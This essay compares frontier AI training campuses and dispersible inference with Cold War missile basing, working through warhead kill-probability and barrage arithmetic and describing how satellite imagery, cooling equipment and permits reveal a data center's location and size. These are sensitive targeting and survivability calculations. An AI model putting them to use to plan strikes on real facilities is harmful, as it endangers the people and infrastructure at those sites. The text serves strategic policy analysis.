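# Concentrated AI training and dispersible inference: which would survive an attack

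## Why training gathers in one place and inference need not

Companies train the most capable AI models, called frontier models, in a small number of very large data centers. A finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run it almost anywhere. Military planners draw a similar distinction between missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can map years ahead, and missiles on trucks or submarines, which move. If the comparison holds, an attack on a country's AI industry could stop it from making new models but leave its existing models working. That matters to anyone who hopes to halt an AI project by threatening its buildings, and to anyone who has to protect one. Whether the comparison holds depends first on the engineering reasons training gathers in one place, and on how far those reasons also apply to inference (running a trained model to produce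 answers or actions).

### What the file contains

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It does this by multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, which are called weights.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published its dimensions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion weights arranged in 61 layers. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of each table of weights. The first table has 129,280 rows, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and 7,168 columns, for a total of 927 million weights. Most of the 61 layers hold a little over 11 billion weights each, nearly all of them in 257 small sub-networks called experts. Each token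 passes through only a few experts, so the model uses about 37 billion weights for each token.

At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 1.3 terabytes, so the entire product of the training run fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

### One training step

Training begins with random numbers, called weights, and improves them in steps. The simplest way to share the work among many machines is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the weights and reads its own portion of the text.

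In each training step, the chips divide a batch of text among themselves. For most of DeepSeek-V3's training, a batch was 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens each, or 63 million tokens in all. Each group of chips runs its passages through the model and measures how far off each prediction was. It then works backwards through the layers, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, to find whether a small nudge up or down in each weight would have reduced the error. The result is the gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights. Uncompressed, it has one entry per weight, or 671 billion entries for DeepSeek-V3.

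At this point each group has a different gradient because it processed different text. The groups average their gradients and apply the average, so their copies of the weights are identical again. In this method, called synchronous training, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed chip can keep thousands of others waiting. For that reason operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can resume. A checkpoint is bigger than the finished file because the optimizer DeepSeek used (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) also keeps two running averages for every weight, but operators can still store a copy of it in another city.

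The machines are kept close together because of the averaging. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates how long it would take over ordinary internet connections in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, typical for a household, and 32 bits for each entry in the gradient. The factor of two below covers sending and receiving.

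2 × 671 billion entries × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

14.8 trillion tokens of training text ÷ 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000 updates

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

(The true number of updates is a little higher, because DeepSeek used smaller batches for the first 469 billion tokens. At 5,000 years it hardly matters.)

To complete 235,000 updates in sixty days, the machines must finish one about every 22 seconds. Even if they spent all of that time on the transfer and none on the arithmetic, each connection would have to carry about 2 trillion bits per second, more than 30,000 times the household figure. Epoch AI calculates that a household connection could support a model of up to about 600 million weights if each exchange may take ten minutes. That is less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

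So builders put the chips side by side, where the cables are short and can carry that much. The 5,000-year figure assumes the naive method, however. Engineers can exchange gradients less often and compress them, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold or more with some loss of quality. The calculation explains why training campuses exist, but it doesn't prove that nobody could train a large model without one.

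### One request

When a user types a question into a finished model, the software splits the question into tokens and looks up each token's row of 7,168 numbers. Those rows pass through the 61 layers, changing at each one, and the model then gives a score to each of the 129,280 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and sends it through the layers to get the next, repeating this until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process.

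Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so two running copies have no updates to reconcile. One can answer a question in Frankfurt while the other answers a different one in Ohio, without exchanging any data. If one stops, the other keeps running at the same speed unless the first copy's users all switch to it.

If a copy of the model is too big for one machine, its owner can put the first layers on one machine and the later layers on another. The first machine then sends the second 7,168 numbers per token, which at two bytes each is about 14 kilobytes. The household connection from Epoch AI's example carries that in about two milliseconds. A question of 1,000 tokens would take about two seconds to send, once, before the answer begins. The volume of data is therefore no obstacle, but each machine still needs a lot of fast memory and every hop adds delay, so a model split this way may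 be slow.

Training and inference traffic are more fairly compared per token, since one training update covers 63 million tokens. If a thousand sites share the training batch, each handles about 63,000 tokens per update but must still send the full 2.7-terabyte gradient, which is about 43 megabytes per token. That is about 3,000 times the 14 kilobytes per token for inference. The gap widens as more sites join, because each handles fewer tokens while the gradient stays the same size.

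Moving the model itself is also quick by this standard. The 1.3-terabyte file would take about two days to send over the same slow connection, and it only has to be sent once.

The engineering allows inference to be dispersed, but an owner has to choose to do it and pay for it, since a big data center is usually a cheaper place to serve millions of people than many small ones. Companies do have some commercial reason to disperse inference, because users notice delay. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives that as a reason to place inference near the people it serves.

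### Four workloads

Dividing AI work into "training" and "inference" is a simplification. AI companies use their chips for at least four kinds of work, which differ in how closely the machines must work together.

Pre-training, the long first stage on large bodies of text, is the case worked through above and binds them most tightly.

Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainers adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and as Epoch AI explains, it takes more chip-hours than computing the gradients. In the asynchronous version, the machines producing attempts use a copy of the weights two to five steps out of date, so work can continue while new weights are in transit. Computing the gradients still behaves like pre-training, but the larger group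 of machines producing attempts could be somewhere else. In INTELLECT-2, a run that the startup Prime Intellect organized over the internet, that group used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights.

Outsiders tend to forget that AI companies also run research experiments. Before committing to a final training run, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models it never releases. Separate experiments can run in different buildings, although a large experiment needs a large cluster of its own.

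Serving users is the fourth, and the loosest.

Some of the best recent evidence on how computing is divided between training and inference comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to the filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that money went to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that $4.1 billion went to research and development and $2.7 billion to inference, or about 60 to 40. The share for customers seems to have fallen while revenue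 grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. However, the two estimates rest on different kinds of source, so the fall may be smaller than it appears, or there may have been none.

The final training run is a small part of research and development compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took 22.6% and 12.3% in periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. The error bars are wide. The percentages measure money, and final runs keep the chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual arithmetic is probably higher.

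These numbers come from different companies and years, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If two thirds of a developer's computing goes to research and development, and 10% to 23% of that goes to final runs, then final runs take 6% to 15% of the total. Denain and Wu count pre-training and reinforcement learning together, so pre-training alone must take less, but how much less is unknown.

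The balance between training and inference looks different across the industry as a whole, and experts disagree about it. Brookings collects their views. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had shifted decisively from training to inference. McKinsey projected that inference would overtake training from 2027. An August 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear, since strong demand might also lead companies to train larger models.

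The agency's view and Anthropic's accounts can both be right, because frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 equalled that of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. That was 10% to 15% of the world's supply, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest presumably runs finished models, or older kinds of AI such as the systems that choose advertisements.

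A final pre-training run is the work that most resembles a silo, but it accounts for only a small share of a developer's yearly computing, which complicates the comparison. The run may still need a whole campus while it lasts, and an attack on that campus would also hit any experiments and customer traffic sharing the site.

### Four questions about survival

Survivability is the chance that enough of a force or system will still work after an attack for it to do its job. The term is used most often for nuclear weapons, but it applies to anything an enemy might want to destroy.

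A large data center is hard to hide from an attacker, and Brookings calls such sites costly to conceal. A copy of the weights is easy to hide on a drive in a safe, but running the model requires hardware that takes up space and draws power. A fair test is therefore whether an attacker could find the running system, not the stored file.

An attacker who has found a target may still fail to destroy it, because thick concrete or air defenses may protect it, or it may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. An attacker can also disable a cluster by cutting off its electricity or cooling, even if every chip in it stays intact. The effect of the attack then depends on how long the repair takes.

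An aimpoint is a separate place an attacker must hit to destroy a system. Ten data centers that each run a full copy of a model make ten aimpoints, provided they don't all depend on some shared piece of equipment. But a synchronous training run spread over ten data centers needs every site to finish each step, so the loss of any one halts the run until the operators rearrange it. Spreading out a system whose parts all have to work together can therefore make it less survivable, because the attacker has more places to choose from and needs to hit only one.

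Whether a system can still do its job after an attack depends on the job. A service that loses half its machines can keep answering, though more slowly or for fewer people, and any surviving copy of the model is as capable as before. A training run that loses half its chips can restart from a checkpoint if the surviving chips can hold the model, but the remaining work takes about twice as long. The nuclear comparison is also weakest on time, because a missile that survives the first attack has to work only once, perhaps within hours, while a training run has to continue for weeks or months, possibly at a site the attacker has already hit.

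## Silos, mobile missiles and submarines

A missile silo is a vertical shaft lined with concrete and steel, with a cover about level with the ground. In 1980 the United States had about 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, about 650 missiles on submarines and about 350 bombers, according to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980). The Soviet Union knew where the silos were, but American planners still trusted them because an attacker had to land a warhead very close to destroy one. A one-megaton explosion could demolish lightly built targets across an area of 441 square miles, but targets hardened to withstand a pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch only across about a third of a square mile.

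By the mid-1960s engineers could see that missiles would become accurate enough to destroy silos, and American planners spent the next 25 years looking for a safer place to put their missiles. Three considerations from that search will matter for data centers: what an enemy can learn in peacetime, how many weapons it needs to destroy each target, and what an owner gives up to hide.

### One warhead against one silo

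Two distances decide whether a silo survives. The lethal radius is how close a warhead must explode to destroy it. The CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius around the aiming point within which half the warheads land. Hobson (1991), in *The ICBM Basing Question*, derives the standard formula from them:

chance that one warhead destroys the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

The formula assumes that misses scatter around the aiming point in a two-dimensional bell curve. It also assumes that every explosion inside the lethal radius destroys the silo and every explosion outside it fails. If the two distances are equal, the chance is one half, by the definition of CEP. With a lethal radius of 300 meters:

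CEP of 200 meters: (300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25, and 1 − 0.5^2.25 ≈ 0.79

Two independent warheads, CEP of 200 meters: 1 − 0.21² ≈ 0.96

CEP of 100 meters: (300 ÷ 100)² = 9, and 1 − 0.5^9 ≈ 0.998

These distances are close to the real ones. Hobson's figures for a half-megaton Soviet warhead and a silo holding a Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, imply a lethal radius of roughly 250 to 290 meters. In 1990, Hobson estimated the CEP of the Soviet SS-18 missile at 200 to 250 meters and expected it to fall to 90 to 125 meters by the mid-1990s.

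Improving accuracy helps the attacker more than increasing explosive power. Halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful, and the defender would have to make the silo about eight times as strong to cancel the gain.

Missiles also fail. If one in five does, two warheads with a CEP of 200 meters destroy the silo about 86 percent of the time, and two with a CEP of 100 meters about 96 percent. The first explosion may also destroy the second warhead before it arrives, so the two aren't fully independent. Allowing for all this, Hobson calculated that an attack with two warheads per silo would leave 9 to 37 percent of American silos intact in 1990 and 1 to 7 percent by the mid-1990s.

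An attacker also has to find the attack worth making, and the Americans and Soviets had both increased the incentive to attack their missiles by putting more warheads on each one. By the 1970s one missile could carry several warheads, each with its own target. The American MX missile carried ten. Hobson measures the incentive as a "price to attack", the number of warheads an attacker uses for each warhead destroyed. It is 0.2 for an MX in an ordinary silo, since two warheads will probably destroy ten. For a single-warhead missile in the same kind of silo it is 2.1, so the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys.

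The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, judged that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force, though it conceded that missiles might be less accurate in war than on a test range. *Comparison of basing modes for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles* describes the vulnerability as theoretical and perhaps not a serious practical concern. Nobody had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once over intercontinental distances, so the calculations were untested. Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left the submarines at sea, and the Department of Defense acknowledged that the country could still retaliate.

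### An area instead of a point

If the attacker doesn't know where a missile is, the CEP hardly matters. The attacker must either search for the missile or barrage the whole area where it might be, spacing the explosions so that their lethal circles cover the ground.

Hobson works this out for Midgetman, a single-warhead missile that the US Air Force was developing in the 1980s to ride on an armored truck. One plan had 500 trucks moving at random over 10,000 square kilometers of government land in the Southwest. A half-megaton warhead would destroy any truck within 1.6 kilometers. If the attacker packs these lethal circles as tightly as possible without overlap, they cover 91 percent of the ground, and the number of warheads per square kilometer is 0.289 divided by the square of the lethal radius in kilometers.

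0.289 ÷ 1.6² ≈ 0.113 warheads per square kilometer

0.113 × 10,000 square kilometers ≈ 1,130 warheads

Some of those warheads would fail, and some trucks would be in the gaps between circles. Hobson estimates that about 15 percent of the trucks would survive, so the attacker would use about 1,130 warheads to destroy 425. That is about 2.6 warheads used for each one destroyed, compared with 0.2 for an MX in a silo, and it assumes the trucks get no warning. With a few minutes' warning, the trucks could spread out over a larger area and raise that ratio further.

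Better aim would barely change the result, because an error of 100 meters or so is small compared with a circle of 1.6-kilometer radius. The truck's toughness matters a great deal. Hobson estimates that the same warhead would destroy the Soviet SS-25, a missile on an unarmored truck, from 7.1 kilometers away. To force an attacker to use the same 1,100 or so warheads, the SS-25s would have to roam across 190,000 square kilometers, about the area of Nebraska.

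A submarine has more room to move. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Small Submarine Basing of MX* (1981), a study for Congress, covers a hypothetical case in which a Soviet aircraft spots a submarine and then loses it. At 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles a day later, a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles. If each explosion sinks submarines within 5 nautical miles, the attacker needs 500 to 600 weapons to be sure of sinking that one submarine. A diagram in the same study uses a radius of 3.5 nautical miles, which raises the number to 1,130, so the number depends heavily on how tough the submarine is.

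An attacker with no sightings would need more than 30,000 high-yield weapons to barrage the whole operating area. In 1983 the Soviet Union had a little over 5,000 warheads on its ICBMs. Responding to 20 or 30 mistaken sightings would take another 10,000 to 15,000 weapons.

### Twenty-five years of looking for a hiding place

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered STRAT-X, the first big American study of the problem, in November 1966. He was worried about the growing number of Soviet missiles and about Soviet defenses that might shoot down American ones. He wanted to protect a second-strike force, meaning one that could survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. It had to be able to destroy about a third of the Soviet Union's population and industry (National Security Archive, 2010).

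The STRAT-X team considered some 125 ideas and studied nine in detail, according to Air Force Magazine's *STRAT-X* (2010). They included missiles in granite tunnels, on canal boats and on surface ships hiding among ordinary traffic. The team judged them mainly by how much each pound of payload that would survive an attack would cost, compared with what the Soviet Union would have to spend to destroy it.

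One volume was written as a staff paper for the Soviet defense minister. Its fictional author expected reasonable success against missiles on trucks, even though the team had given the trucks 65,000 square miles of public land to drive around. But the author conceded that a very quiet, slow submarine was "indeed a difficult problem".

The team designed a quiet, slow submarine with a small reactor. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, insisted that it be capable of a burst of speed to escape, which required a much bigger reactor and boat. The Navy built the larger version, which carries the Trident missile and is still in service.

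The search for a way to base missiles on land that would survive an attack took longer and was less successful. By 1980 the government had settled on shelters. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes the plan President Carter approved, which was to hide 200 MX missiles among some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest. Crews would move the missiles from time to time so that outsiders couldn't tell which shelters were full.

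At ten warheads per missile, the shelters would hold 2,000 warheads. Sending one warhead to every shelter would take 4,600, nearly all the ICBM warheads the Soviet Union had. The Department of Defense wanted Soviet leaders to see this in advance and decide that an attack was pointless.

The scheme depended on keeping secret which shelters held missiles. If a spy or a sensor could identify them, the attacker would have 200 aimpoints instead of 4,600, and 400 warheads would cover each of them twice. Hobson studied a similar scheme that hid missiles among 2,500 silos, with trucks carrying either a missile or a dummy on their rounds. With single-warhead missiles, its price to attack was 11 while the locations stayed secret and about 2 once they were known.

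Shelters also need a lot of land, and people in the American West objected strongly to having missiles driven around it. The Reagan administration doubted the plan when it took office and appointed a panel to look at alternatives. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (September 1981) identified five feasible ways to base the missile with reasonable prospects of survival. Each had serious risks, high costs, important uncertainties or significant drawbacks, and none was likely to make the missile survivable much before the end of the decade.

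The MX missile was supposed to be based somewhere less vulnerable than silos. In April 1983, however, Reagan proposed putting 100 of them in existing Minuteman silos (Reagan Library, 1983), and the Air Force eventually put 50 there.

The same proposal began design work on a small single-warhead missile, which became Midgetman. The missile fitted the Scowcroft commission's advice to make each target less valuable. The Air Force tested it but canceled it in 1992, after the Cold War ended. The American evidence on mobile land missiles therefore consists mostly of calculations. The Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles in large numbers and kept many of them in garages.

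### How hiding works and how it fails

The best-known wartime test of mobile launchers came in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles, most of them at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from launchers mounted on trucks and trailers. The American-led coalition controlled the air and flew about 1,500 strikes against Scud-related targets, though only a minority were against mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), an official study, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any.

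Iraqi crews hid during the day, set up quickly and drove away soon after firing, so a pilot who saw the flash of a launch often found nothing on arrival. They also used decoys, and from the air an ordinary truck could look like a launcher. The hunt may have helped, since Iraq fired fewer missiles per day after the first week or so, but the crews kept firing until the end of the war. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear country would have to find and destroy launchers far more reliably, and before they fired.

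The Iraqi launchers had already left their bases. Hobson distinguishes between mobile missiles that move around routinely and those that stay in known garages until there is a warning. All 200 SS-25s that the Soviet Union had deployed by 1990 were kept in garages, in groups of up to nine, with the garages in each group only about 100 meters apart. Hobson calculated that a single American Trident submarine could destroy 500 missiles based this way, at a price to attack of 0.2, which is no better than for an MX in a silo. The trucks would need about 50 minutes to reach safety, including the time to detect the attack and start the engines, but a missile fired from a submarine offshore could arrive in 15 minutes or less.

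The United States planned to put MX missiles on trains. If trains carrying 500 warheads were already scattered at random over a rail network of 160,000 kilometers, an attacker would have to use 40 warheads for each one destroyed. If the same trains were still at their seven bases, the ratio would be 0.04, a thousand times lower. The United States planned to keep the trains at bases because of worries about running nuclear missiles on public railways.

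Submarines have the same weakness in port. The fleet that the Office of Technology Assessment designed for the MX missile had 51 submarines, of which 28 would normally be at sea. In a crisis the Navy could raise that to 38 or 40 by rushing others to sea. A surprise attack outside a crisis would catch more than 40 percent of the fleet in port or in overhaul, at known locations.

Sensors have improved enormously since these studies. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that hardening and concealment, the two old ways of protecting nuclear weapons, are failing. According to a summary King's College London published for a talk by Lieber, accuracy has undercut hardening and remote sensing has undercut concealment, so arsenals are now far harder to protect. Lieber and Press think that new possibilities have emerged for disarming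 counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.

The first half of the argument follows from the formula above, and the second half depends on how old the attacker's information is. Hobson assumes that the Midgetman truck would average 45 kilometers per hour. If the attacker last saw it an hour before the warheads arrive, it could be anywhere within 45 kilometers, and a barrage would need about 700 warheads to cover that area. If the attacker last saw it ten minutes before, it would be within 7.5 kilometers and about 20 warheads would be enough, while a sighting two minutes before would reduce the number to one.

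A country that watches constantly can therefore cut the number of warheads an attack needs by a factor of hundreds, but flight time limits this advantage. If a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive, a moving truck can get far enough away that the attacker needs about 180 warheads to destroy it, unless the warheads can be re-aimed in flight. A truck that stays parked because its crew believes nobody has seen it gets no such protection.

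Submarines are the hardest case for Lieber and Press. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reply that the article gives no technically valid basis for applying its conclusion to American missile submarines. Their reply is less reassuring for a country with noisier or fewer submarines, and it leaves the argument about trucks and silos largely unanswered.

Older American work gives Snyder and Pelopidas limited support. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment examined many ways to detect a submarine, including sonar, radar and chemical traces in the water. It found each one either too weak to threaten the fleet or easy to defeat with cheap countermeasures. That finding predates most of the sensors that Lieber and Press have in mind. The office also pointed out that putting more missiles to sea would expose more of them to any single breakthrough in finding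 submarines.

### What it costs to hide

A hidden force is harder to communicate with. Submarines receive orders by very low frequency radio, using a long trailing wire or a buoy. The shore stations that send these signals probably wouldn't survive an attack, so aircraft would have to take over. To reply or receive a large amount of data, a submarine has to raise a mast above the surface. Firing a few of its missiles may give away its position and put the rest at risk, which is why the Office of Technology Assessment preferred many small submarines with four missiles each.

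Mobility also makes a missile less accurate. A silo's position is known to within a few feet, whereas the crew of a truck or submarine must work out where they are before they fire. Satellites or ground beacons can help, but an enemy might attack those first.

Custody was a problem mainly on land. The Department of Defense wanted nuclear weapons kept well away from the public and safe from terrorists, which is easier at a fenced silo than on a public road. As early as 1967, the STRAT-X team noticed that campers, anglers and rock collectors were increasingly using the land where it wanted to drive missiles.

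Cost was another problem. Each wing of STRAT-X's truck-borne missiles would have needed 5,606 support staff. The 51 submarines in the 1981 study had room for 204 missiles, about twice the 100 that the planners wanted ready at sea. Building the submarines on schedule would probably have required three shipyards that weren't making submarines at the time, and the Navy would have had to find and train new crews.

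### Who fires first

Planners accepted these costs partly to avoid losing a war and partly because they thought vulnerable missiles could cause one. Suppose that two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads per missile, and that two warheads have a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo. The country that fires first uses 20 missiles and destroys about 96 of the other's, which leaves it with 80 missiles against about 4. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first, even if neither wants a war.

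If each missile instead carries just one warhead, a country that fires all 100 of its missiles, two at each silo, destroys about 48 of its opponent's. It then has none left, while its opponent has about 52, so waiting looks much better.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic account of the first situation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. The danger arises because shooting first is an advantage, and it grows as each considers what the other must be thinking.

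A government with vulnerable missiles can also launch them while the enemy's are still in the air. The Department of Defense thought it useful to keep the Soviets unsure whether the United States would do this, but unwise to depend on it. Soviet ICBMs would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and confirming the attack and carrying out the launch would take most of that time. Missiles from submarines might leave 5 to 10 minutes for the whole process. If the government relied on this option, a false alarm could start the war. An enemy could also jam or attack the warning system, and the president might have to decide without clear evidence of an attack.

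A force that can survive an attack removes most of this pressure. If an attack on submarines at sea would fail, the attacker gains nothing by trying, and the side that owns them can wait to find out what is happening, which the Office of Technology Assessment called a "wait-and-see attitude". The office also reported the opposing view that missiles on American soil deter blackmail better, because an enemy who threatens them has to threaten the United States itself.

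Mobile missiles kept in garages bring back some of the problem because they are safe only after they leave. Their owner has to send them out early in a crisis, when the other side is watching. Hobson warns that such movements could themselves be destabilizing, since they may look like preparations to fire. Missiles that move constantly avoid this, provided the area they roam in peacetime is already too big to barrage.

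Experts disagree about how much an arsenal's vulnerability matters. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, describes the worry that countries with small arsenals have a reason to use them early and on a large scale, before they lose them. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports the optimists' reply that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because an attacker would have to accept some chance that a few weapons survive. This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, since one surviving missile can destroy a city.

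## The gigawatt training campus as a fixed target

In late November 2026 the largest AI data center in the world was Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. It has the computing power of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, and cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50 percent. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor.

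Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. By that rule of thumb, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion.

Colossus 2 went up very fast, partly because it started in an existing million-square-foot warehouse, which the company bought in March 2025. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports 200 megawatts running six months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first cluster to October, because satellite images from September 8 show gas turbines that weren't yet fully connected. The site's capacity had roughly doubled by April 2026 and doubled again by June. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027.

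OpenAI's main campus, in Abilene, Texas, is a more ordinary case because the builders started with bare land. They began clearing it at the end of May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building was running by late September 2025, and the last two of eight probably started around November 1, 2026. Each building draws 103 megawatts, for a total of 824. The campus holds roughly 400,000 chips, each with the computing power of about two and a half H100s. Together they equal 1.019 million H100s, at a cost of $31.2 billion.

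Amazon's campus for Anthropic near New Carlisle, Indiana, covers 1,200 acres, or nearly two square miles, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts it at 1,037 megawatts and $39.3 billion, but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, because Amazon's own chips there do less computing per watt.

These figures go out of date within weeks. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should overtake them all in 2028, with 2,263 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so even the order of the top three could be wrong.

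### How outsiders find and measure a campus

To find a data center, Epoch AI's researchers start with news stories, company announcements and building permits, then look for the site in commercial or free satellite images. In one case they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

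A big AI data center looks different from a warehouse mainly because of the equipment outside it. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so rows of large fans usually stand beside the building or on its roof. The site also has backup generators and a substation that connects it to the grid.

The cooling fans reveal a campus's size as well as its location. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, dimensions and number of fans. Researchers count the units in a picture, multiply by the heat each can remove, and divide by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

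Much of the rest is in permits and company disclosures. An owner normally needs an air-pollution permit that lists the site's diesel generators. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, and SpaceX gave chip counts for Colossus 2 when it filed to sell shares.

The method has gaps. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, researchers at first mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Even where researchers have measured everything, they often can't tell which company is using the chips, let alone whether it is using them to train a new model or to serve customers. An intelligence agency presumably knows more, but it couldn't determine this from satellite images either.

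### Compared with a silo

An enemy can therefore locate a campus at least as easily as a silo, and years before the location matters. In other respects, the two are less alike than the comparison suggests.

A weapon's accuracy determines whether a hardened missile silo survives, but it hardly matters against a data center campus, which is two square miles of light industrial buildings. The campus's size offers a little protection against conventional weapons, since a hit on one of the eight buildings at Abilene would leave the other seven standing.

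How useful the seven surviving buildings are depends on the workload. If all eight are training one model synchronously, the run stops, though perhaps not for long. The operators can resume on seven-eighths of the hardware if the surviving buildings have power and cooling, and the remaining work then takes about a seventh longer.

A missile silo holds a finished weapon, which a government can fire if it sees an attack coming. Training a model takes months, so with half an hour's warning a campus's operators can save a checkpoint and get people out, but they can't finish the model. A vulnerable campus therefore doesn't create the same pressure to shoot first in a crisis that vulnerable missiles do. It may create slower pressure, since an enemy who fears the finished model has a reason to attack before the run ends.

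The closest parallel to a gigawatt training campus is the MX missile, whose ten warheads made its silo worth attacking. AI companies are likewise concentrating more computing capacity at single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at around 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### What is slow to replace

Servers and networking make up about two thirds of the cost of a campus. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and buyers want more than the factories can make, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Still, the factories make a great many. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9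 months*. If the running total grows at about the same rate:

20 million × 2.5 = 50 million sold by the end of 2026

50 million − 20 million = 30 million sold during 2026

1.475 million ÷ 30 million × 52 weeks ≈ 2.6 weeks

This crude estimate suggests that the world's factories could replace Colossus 2's chips in under three weeks if they supplied no other customers, which is unrealistic. The owner's actual wait would depend on whether it could get priority over other buyers, perhaps with a government's help. A country that can't legally buy the best chips might not be able to replace them at all.

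Electrical equipment may take longer to replace than chips. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and American buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. At Abilene, the main one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished when the first building opened, sixteen months after land clearing began. A new grid connection takes even longer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. An owner who rebuilt on the same land would presumably keep the old connection, but the attacker would already know the location. A company in a hurry can start on its own gas turbines, as happened at Colossus 2.

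Cooling is easier because it comes in repeated units that a contractor can add row by row. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers in place about six months after land clearing began. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, though that is in peacetime.

The weights are another matter. Take a checkpoint the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and allow eight bytes for each weight to cover the optimizer's running averages. Over a good business internet connection of 10 billion bits per second:

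671 billion weights × 8 bytes ≈ 5.4 trillion bytes

5.4 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second ≈ 72 minutes

A model ten times as large would take half a day to send. A company that sends a copy to another city every day would therefore lose at most a day or two of training if the campus were destroyed. If it keeps every copy on site, it could lose all of the training.

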